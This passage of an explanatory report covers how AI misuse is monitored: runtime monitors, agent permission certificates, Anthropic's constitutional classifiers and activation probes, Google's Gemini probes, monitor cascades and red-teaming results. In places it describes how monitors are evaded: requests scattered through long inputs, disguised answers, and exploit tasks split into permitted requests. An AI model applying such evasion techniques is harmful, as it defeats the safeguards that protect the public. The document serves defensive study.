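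Computer scientists have studied the same division of labour for ordinary programs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a rule. For example, a rule might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send.

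Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that forbid some bad event, where any violation shows up at a definite point in a single run. A rule against leaking a secret can fall outside this class, because whether a program leaks the secret may depend on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program actually did. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads a file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

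Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) compares monitors with static checks, which accept or reject a program before it runs. A static check can enforce a rule exactly only if some procedure can always determine, in finite time, whether a program obeys it. "The program stops within 100 steps" is such a rule. The program can read at most 100 symbols in that time, so the checker can try every possible input of that length, much as the provider tried all 8,000 prompts. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever overwrite the part of the disk that starts the computer. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can block the attempt when it happens.

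A monitor with the same information as a static check can therefore enforce every rule that the static check can, and some others. Hamlen and colleagues still see practical reasons to prefer static checks for some rules. Static checks don't slow the program down, and they find the problem before the program has done anything that somebody must undo.

This comparison applies only partly to AI models. A ten-character field has a finite number of entries, so in principle all of them could be tested, given enough time. Schneider's monitor also recognises a violation with certainty, whereas a classifier gives only an estimate. An approver and a classifier also rarely have the same information. Hamlen and colleagues note that when two checks are based on different descriptions of a program, each may enforce rules that the other can't. This is closer to the penetration tester's case, in which the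 approver has the contract and the monitor has the request.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which are models that can act by using software tools. It describes an email add-on with code that sends whatever text the agent supplies and written instructions that tell the agent what to put in the message. The instructions in a safe version specify a fixed template, while those in a malicious version tell the agent to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who checks only the code cannot tell them apart.

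Li and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's evidence can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, a sound approval process must keep run-time checks for both. In that case, the missing evidence first appears just before the tool runs, when the system has the actual message and the user's request.

Their own system checks each call at that moment. In tests on eight benchmarks with three model families, it had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. It lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. The tested version could allow some calls that one of its checks had blocked, so the full guarantee they proved for a stricter version doesn't apply to it.

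### Certificates of permitted behaviour

An approver can write down what an agent may do and have software enforce it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes "behaviour certificates", which list the tools, files and commands that an agent may use. An organisation inspects the agent, approves the list and signs the certificate, and the software that runs the agent then blocks anything not on the list. For example, a certificate can prevent an agent that reads invoices from scheduling payments, even if a forged invoice fools the model.

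Permissions can depend on the details of an action as well as on the tool. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes an agent that has to delete a user's draft notes once they are more than 30 days old. The model proposes each deletion, and a small, separately checked program allows or blocks it. The program allows the agent to delete the user's own 52-day-old meeting notes but blocks it from deleting a shared team document, and the agent then has to revise its plan.

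The situation can change between approval and action. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the agent never holds the passwords needed to make changes itself. It passes a signed certificate to a broker program, which checks that the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked and that the system hasn't changed since approval.

Certificates like these could hold an approved penetration tester to the contract by letting the agent access only the client's network addresses, and only until the contract ends. This works only if the provider, or someone it trusts, runs the enforcement software. A tester who runs the agent on a private laptop could remove the restriction. The certificate also governs only the actions the agent takes through tools. If the model writes an exploit as text, the tester can copy it and use it anywhere.

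Enforcement also can't correct a bad approval. *Agenra* (2026) routes every tool call through a core program with mathematically proved properties. The program confirms that an approval exists and marks it as used, but it can't check whether the reviewer was right to give it. Neelou and colleagues warn that a badly written certificate can give a false sense of security.

### Changes that void an approval

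An approval rests on tests of a particular system, which can later change. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose tying each approval to an exact deployment. The approval would specify the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment and the person responsible. A model update, a new tool, wider access rights or a weaker control could void or narrow the approval. If many agents share a platform, a breach of the platform's limits would void all their approvals.

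For the menu-based advice tool, four kinds of change matter most.

| Change | What the earlier tests no longer show | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | How the model answers any of the prompts | All the samples |
| New tool | What the model can do besides writing text | Tests of every task that could use the tool |
| Changed prompt or menu | How the model answers prompts with the new wording | All samples of the affected prompts |
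| New class of customer | Who will use the answers, and for what | The review of users and likely misuse |

The last change is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Advice on the weak points of a shop's alarm system may be harmless when only shop owners can subscribe to the tool, but riskier when the tool is open to the public.

Not every change calls for new tests. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes aviation as a model, where engineers use approved software tools to help certify aircraft. When a tool changes, engineers analyse the effects and must renew the approval only where the change affects how the tool's results support certification. By that standard, changing the colour of the advice tool's menus would not require renewed approval, but adding a sentence to its hidden instructions could, because it might change every answer. The standard is harder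 to apply to a model update, since nobody can tell from the new weights which answers will change.

A developer can put off this work by staying on a fixed version of the model, but only while the provider supports it. When OpenAI released a fixed version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, it promised to support it until at least 1 June. An approval that depended on that version could have needed new tests after three months.

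Quicker checks can show whether a full set of tests is necessary. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) certifies how reliably an agent picks the right tool from a fixed collection. When the collection changes, a quick test measures how much the shortlist of candidate tools has shifted, and only a large shift triggers a full evaluation. Similarly, after a small change to a prompt, a provider could sample a few hundred menu combinations before deciding whether to run the full set of tests. A small sample can easily miss one bad prompt, though, so this suits uses where a rare failure does little harm.

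Old records can also replace some new tests. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replay an agent's logs to predict the effect of a proposed change. Where the agent would have acted exactly as before, the log already contains the result. In one experiment, they considered two new safety rules that would refuse some of an agent's actions but let it try again. A log of 7,200 past tasks wasn't enough to decide whether to approve either rule, because it contained no examples of what the agent did after such a refusal. They conclude that organisations have to plan for this evidence in advance by deciding what to log and saving the system's state at points from which they can rerun it.

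## Checking every request with classifiers and probes

When users can type freely, the provider has to check requests as they arrive, usually with a classifier. Anthropic has described how it builds classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Building a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not get from the model. Their list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Listing allowed content is essential for keeping false refusals down, because the classifier has to learn that most chemistry is harmless.

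The developers then generate a large number of labelled examples with a "helpful-only" language model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. It writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The helpful-only model also invents new attacks. The developers also add ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

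Next, the developers fine-tune a language model on this material, which means they train an existing model further for one job. Sharma and colleagues compared this approach with simply giving a model written instructions for spotting harmful text. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run, partly because a smaller model could do the work. Developers can also fix a weakness by adding examples of it to the training data. If a new threat appears, they edit the constitution and generate new training data.

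The developers then set the classifier's threshold by measuring how often it would interrupt ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues measured this on data that included WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. For conversations with several messages, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the model's refusal rate.

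Users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier can't wait until the answer is finished. After each token, it gives a new score predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would stop an answer that scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85 at the fourth token, even if the fifth would have scored only 0.4.

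The highest score so far therefore decides the outcome, and the training has to reflect that. But using only the highest score from the start of training is unstable, because the classifier learns from only one token in each example. So Sharma and colleagues first train the classifier on every token's own score and gradually shift to the highest score so far.

The surrounding software has to work too. During testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, enough for a substantial paragraph. As a result, one participant seemed to have defeated the classifiers completely.

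### The first version, January 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means authorising people to try to defeat a defence in order to measure and improve it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. Anthropic gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

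Universal jailbreaks matter most because a beginner trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps. Suppose a process has ten steps, and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting the detailed answer each step needs. The attacker would get all ten answers only about once in 165 tries. With a jailbreak that works reliably on every question, the attacker would get all ten on the first try.

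The prototype was far too strict for real use, though, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

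The red-teamers had attacked only the prototype, so nobody had shown that one system could both withstand sustained human attack and rarely refuse ordinary users' requests. The refusal rate also depended on how much the constitution covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Judging the whole exchange

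The 2025 system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further testing that found weaknesses in this arrangement. An attacker could scatter a request through a long input so that no part looked harmful, but the model could still put it together. An attacker could also get the model to word its answer so that it seemed harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. In both cases, the evidence of harm came from combining text that the two classifiers judged separately.

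Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy less.

An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, removes much of this advantage. It first scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes. The system stores the classifier's calculations on the request so it doesn't repeat them for every new piece of the answer. Anthropic didn't need a special training method, because its existing input classifier worked well when given whole exchanges.

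The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, because a larger model now checked the answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the more capable model rather than from checking the request and answer together.

### Probing the model's internal activations

A separate classifier has to process all the text again, even though the served model has already processed it. An activation probe avoids most of this work. As a language model handles each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. The probe reads these numbers and calculates a score:

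zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, with the lists from all the layers joined together. W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training sets both. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and then converts the score into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

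Running a probe takes very little computing. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe reads 188,416 numbers for each token. It does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

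A single token can get a high score by chance. To prevent one such token from stopping an answer, *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

aₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, which gives a probability of about 5%. If all 16 score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. The probe therefore responds to a run of suspicious tokens but not to an isolated one. In use, the system replaces this average with a running average that gives recent scores more weight, because that way it only has to store one number between tokens.

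Training the probe involves a further difficulty, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would treat the paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would learn to give it a probability of 50%, which is useless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* solves this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others:

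wₜ = exp(aₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × L(y, σ(aₜ))

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and training adjusts the probe to make the total penalty small. The constant τ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If an exchange had just two scores, −3 and 3, the score of 3 would get 99.75% of the weight.

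In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once harmful content appears. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets both a large weight and a large penalty. This suits a system in which a single alarm stops the answer.

Anthropic tested its probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a very small separate classifier and nearly as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The averaging and the weighted loss both improved the results, and the probe did worse with fewer layers. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists might face more interruptions than the overall refusal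 rate suggests.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. The two tend to make different mistakes because one reads activations and the other reads text. Two separate classifiers gave more similar scores, so combining them helped less. Anthropic chose the best mixture using the same attacks it reported results on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. An equal mixture did almost as well.

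The final system calculates its score as

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

It runs the separate classifier only on exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, which saves most of the cost.

### How often attackers succeeded

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports red-teaming results for four systems, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. For each question, a language model listed the important points in an unguarded model's answer. An answer that a participant obtained counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded answer against that list. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

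| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, followed by probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

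The rates improve at each step, but the counts are small. The ranges in the last column show how uncertain the rates are, even if we generously assume that the attempts were independent. If the first and last systems were equally strong, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the last system's favour about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that used them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour less than 5% of the time.

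The last system also received fewer than a third as many attempts as the first. Dividing by the number of attempts corrects for this only partly, because attackers usually fail many times before they succeed, and a short campaign may end before then. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

The conditions also changed. The four systems guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. It also gave participants some sample questions with the lists used for grading, which probably made those systems easier to attack.

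Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions despite the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work. One did so against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The bounty programme found none against the two later systems. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the pair of exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't establish that none exists, and a well-funded attacker might find one in the same way.

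False refusals also fell, but exchange classifiers and probes can't explain most of the improvement since 2025. Sharma and colleagues had reported 0.38 percentage points for the 2025 design, but the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which is already close to the final system's 0.05%. The single exchange classifier refused even less, at 0.038%, so the final system's main advantage over it was that it used less compute.

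### Long inputs and Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes checked only the requests, not the model's answers. Cybersecurity is a difficult test because legitimate and criminal work can look almost the same, as with the penetration tester's request.

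Long inputs were particularly difficult for probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash can accept about a million tokens, so a short harmful request may be surrounded by an entire codebase. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole input, so the request barely changes the result. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the harmful request.

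A probe could use the highest token score instead, but a long input gives it many chances to be wrong. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, an input of 900,000 tokens would cause at least one about 59% of the time. One probe of this kind wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work is a compromise. It takes an average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Within each run, tokens that the probe has learned to treat as more relevant count for more, a technique called attention. This table compares it with some of the alternatives:

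| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention over the whole input | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention over the whole input, with training on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

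Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the computers' fastest memory. The ten-token probe achieved similar results after training only on short inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model that also worked from written instructions, missed 55% of the long attacks.

The last column covers short requests that another model rewrote to hide their purpose. The ten-token probe missed more than 40% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Many of their results also have wide margins of error, so small differences between probes mean little. Even so, the work helped Google put probes into its public Gemini products.

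These results raise a question about Anthropic's probe, which also uses a running average. Google's simple probe with a running average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's probe may do better because it reads every layer and was trained with the weighted loss, while Google's read only one layer. However, Anthropic's comparison of probes and separate classifiers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about inputs of several hundred thousand tokens.

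### Monitors in use in September 2026

By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were using models' internal activations to monitor their most capable public models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cybersecurity monitor much like the final system above. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier. The two together decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers those the most likely route to widespread abuse. In most products, a blocked request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

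According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules, decides which kind of risk the answer presents and whether to block it. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers read GPT-6 Astra's activations while it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. A false alarm at this stage therefore delays the answer briefly instead of blocking it.

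These activation classifiers take little compute to run, but OpenAI has to train them separately for each model, because the same content produces different activations in different models. A provider can't rely on them for a new model until it has done that training. Text classifiers don't have this problem.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, which gives some idea of how well the model and monitors work together. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so some of the gain may have come from refusing more requests in general rather than from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

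OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming companies more information than ordinary users get, including which safeguard had blocked a request. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. These searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outside attackers can't see. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks and continued testing.

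Better classifiers might not stop attackers who split a task into permitted requests. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 never produced a complete working exploit by itself. In ten sessions, however, the testers divided the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and Fable 5.1 answered them without being told the target or the overall aim. In four of those sessions, the testers then obtained a working exploit with the help of a less capable model, which supplied the critical attack steps.

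Anthropic expects less capable models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make these cases less serious. But the classifier applied its rules correctly, so moving the threshold or adding training examples would not obviously help. The account's history might reveal the splitting, but it wouldn't show work done on another company's model.

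## Arranging monitors in stages to cut their cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both run their monitors in a cascade, where a cheap monitor screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The escalation rate is the share of traffic that one stage passes to the next. A cascade can cut the cost of monitoring many times over, but the expensive monitor never examines anything that the cheap one does not flag.

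### The cost of two stages

Every request incurs the cost of the first stage, and only escalated requests incur the cost of the second. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the escalation rate is e, the average cost per request is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives enough figures to check this formula. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, then

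C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Even with no escalations, the cost would still be 0.333, so Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage to save much more.

Its later system uses an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so

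C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about one-eighth of 0.433, which again agrees with Anthropic's figures. The table shows how much compute each of the four systems uses, with the rebuilt 2025 design set at 100.

| System | Escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | – | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | – | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 10% | 27.8 |
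| Probe, followed by probe and classifier together | 5.5% | 3.5 |

Using two stages explains only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. By the formula, it cut the cost by a factor of 2.3, and newer models and more efficient software account for the other factor of 2.3. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a threefold saving from the updated second-stage classifier alone, so either that figure is too high or the cascade saved a little less than the formula predicts.

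The original 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the rebuilt version added about the same, the final system adds less than 1%.

When the first stage is nearly free, the cost depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. Doubling that rate from 5.5% to 11% would double the cost. In the older cascade, doubling it from 10% to 20% would add only 23%.

The escalation rate also varies between customers. A probe that escalates anything related to cybersecurity might pass on few of an ordinary customer's requests but nearly all of a penetration-testing firm's. The cascade would save almost nothing on that firm's traffic, and if the first stage cost a third as much as the second, as in the older design, it would cost about a third more than using the second stage alone.

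### How the first stage limits detection

In a cascade that examines only escalated cases further, a harmful request has to trigger both stages before the system stops it. If the first stage escalates a share d₁ of harmful requests, and the second catches a share d₂ of those, the overall detection rate is

D = d₁ × d₂

For example, a first stage that escalates 95% of harmful requests and a second that catches 90% of those give a detection rate of 85.5%. If the first stage escalates only 80%, even a perfect second stage can't raise the detection rate above 80%.

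The first stage therefore has to flag far more traffic than the system will refuse. This is acceptable because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing but doesn't interrupt the user. Anthropic's final system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, or about 110 escalations for each refusal.

A provider can easily overlook what the first stage misses, because nothing else examines the requests it lets through. Suppose that 100 of a million daily requests are harmful and the first stage escalates 95 of them. The other five are among the roughly 945,000 requests it lets through, and a random check of 1,000 of these would almost certainly find none. Running the second stage on every request for a day might find them, but would cost the same as running the probe cascade for 18 days. Testing the first stage on known attacks is more practical. For its first cascade, Anthropic set the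 first-stage threshold so that the stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks in its red-teaming data.

Such a test may still give little information about new kinds of attack. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a three-stage cascade for detecting jailbreaks. It starts with a filter for fixed phrases. Next, a classifier that needs little compute scores each remaining prompt from 0 to 1 by the words and letter patterns in it. The classifier blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and sends the rest to a small neural network.

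Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on 3,196 attacks from collections not used to train its lightweight classifier. The first two stages missed 2,307 of them, and the neural network recovered only 397, so the full cascade caught about 40%. The neural network by itself caught 97.5%. In the cascade, most of the missed attacks did not reach it because their wording differed from the lightweight classifier's training data, and the classifier gave them confidently low scores.

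The test included only 100 harmless prompts, and the neural network's reported accuracy implies that it flagged about 40 of them. So the comparison shows how much a first stage can keep from reaching a later one, but not that the neural network would monitor ordinary traffic well.

Widening the range of scores that GuardChain escalates, from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, raised detection of unfamiliar attacks from about 31% to 40%. It made almost no difference on familiar attacks, so a provider that tested only those could conclude that the narrower range was just as good.

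An early stage can also make detection worse if its decisions are final. On familiar prompts, the lightweight classifier scored 0.968 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Adding the phrase filter before it lowered the score to 0.909, and adding the neural network raised it only to 0.911. The filter had already decided 18% of cases, and no later stage could correct its mistakes.

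### Combining monitors that make different mistakes

When a case does reach the second stage, the system can combine both monitors' scores. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose each monitor's score contains a random error of typical size σ, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of their average is

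σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If the errors are unrelated, averaging reduces them by 29%. If the correlation is 0.9, it reduces them by only 3%.

For example, suppose a monitor's scores for attacks follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation above the threshold. The monitor misses about 16% of attacks. Averaging its scores with those of an equally good monitor whose errors are unrelated cuts this to about 8%. If the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging lowers it only to about 15%, although the second monitor costs just as much to run.

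This helps explain why Anthropic gained more from pairing a probe with a text classifier than from pairing two text classifiers. On stored conversations, the probe and classifier pair resisted attacks better than the classifier alone and cut the classifier's cost a hundredfold. By the formula, the probe escalated only about 1% of exchanges in that test. Anthropic chose a more cautious setting for live use. Majhi and colleagues likewise found that a word-based classifier and their neural network shared only 23% of their errors on familiar prompts.

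However, combining scores can't catch an attack that the first stage never escalates. GuardChain's monitors made different mistakes, but this hardly helped on unfamiliar attacks because the neural network received only about a fifth of the prompts.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead used two thresholds, as GuardChain does. Their system accepts the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini checking 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, on a measure that weighted false alarms most heavily. Another setting also beat Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, but the result is plausible because Gemini's output could no longer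 replace the probe's when the probe's score was very high or very low.

Both two-threshold systems are based on the assumption that the expensive monitor, often called the expert, is most useful when the probe is uncertain. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) points out two ways this can fail. The probe may be confident but wrong, so a case the expert would have corrected is never sent to the expert. Or the probe may be uncertain about a case that the expert also gets wrong, so consulting the expert wastes money and can make the answer worse.

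They measure the benefit of asking the expert as its "delegation value":

v = (expert's probability for the correct answer) − (probe's probability for the correct answer)

The experiments involved recognising "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than misuse. In one conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was almost certain it was low-stakes, while the expert was correctly almost certain it was high-stakes, so the value of asking the expert was about 1 − 0 = 1. In another, a medical assistant received a routine report on a wrist scan. The probe correctly gave a 95% probability that it was low-stakes, but the expert was almost certain it was high-stakes, so the value was about 0 − 0.95 = −0.95.

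An earlier method escalated the cases whose probe scores were closest to the middle of a batch. With a budget of 20%, it sent the wrist scan to the expert but not the question about the car. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* made the right choice in both cases.

Calculating v requires the correct answer, which isn't available for a new request. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe, on examples with known answers, to predict v from the served model's activations. The system sends a request to the expert whenever the predicted v exceeds a threshold. It can decide as each request arrives, whereas the earlier method had to collect a batch first.

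They choose the threshold by running statistical tests on a separate set of labelled examples. The provider can ask for one of two guarantees:

- The escalation rate will stay within a budget. Among the thresholds that pass the test, the procedure picks the one with the best results.
- Accuracy will reach a target. The procedure then picks the threshold with the fewest escalations, or reports that none passes.

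Each guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%, and applies to the average over many requests. In 500 trials, each with a random split of the data, the escalation rate exceeded a 30% budget 3% to 4% of the time. With an accuracy target of 80%, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for simply picking a threshold that appeared to meet the target on the same examples.

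The extra reliability required escalating more cases, an average of 45.2% compared with 20.8% for the simple approach. In about a third of trials, the method found no threshold it could certify.

Predicting the expert's value also gave better results than looking for uncertain cases. With a 35% budget and a strong expert, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the earlier method. With an expert that was worse than the probe overall, it was 6.6 points higher. The system had learned to escalate only certain kinds of case to the weak expert, and it stopped escalating at around 35% even when the budget allowed 80%.

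These guarantees would be weaker for a misuse monitor. They hold only if future traffic resembles the labelled examples, and attackers look for requests that don't. The test data was also split evenly between the two classes. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, so a provider would need to guarantee the detection rate instead. Most of the budgets tested were also far above the 5.5% that Anthropic escalates. Predicting when the expert will help still seems useful, particularly where an expert tends to overreact to certain legitimate work.

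### Single messages and whole conversations

A provider also has to decide how much text each monitor reads. A monitor that reads the whole conversation on every request can detect a harmful task that the user has split into harmless-looking steps, but it has to reread the earlier messages each time.

In a conversation of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that checks each one alone reads 100 messages in total. A monitor that rereads everything so far reads one message at the first check, two at the second and 100 at the last:

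1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 5,050 messages in a 100-message conversation, about 50 times as many as if it read each message once. For N messages, the ratio is (N + 1) / 2, so it is only about ten for a conversation of 20. Storing the monitor's earlier calculations, as Anthropic does with its exchange classifier, avoids much of the repetition. Rereading only after every tenth message would reduce the total to 550, but harm could go unnoticed for up to nine messages.

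Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured the effect of the extra reading. They assembled about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent carries out tasks with software tools. In some, the user splits a harmful task into steps. In others, an outsider hijacks the agent by planting an instruction in an email or other material it reads. The table shows how many harmful conversations the monitors, which used the language model Gemma 4, caught when they could flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

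| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | Hijackings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

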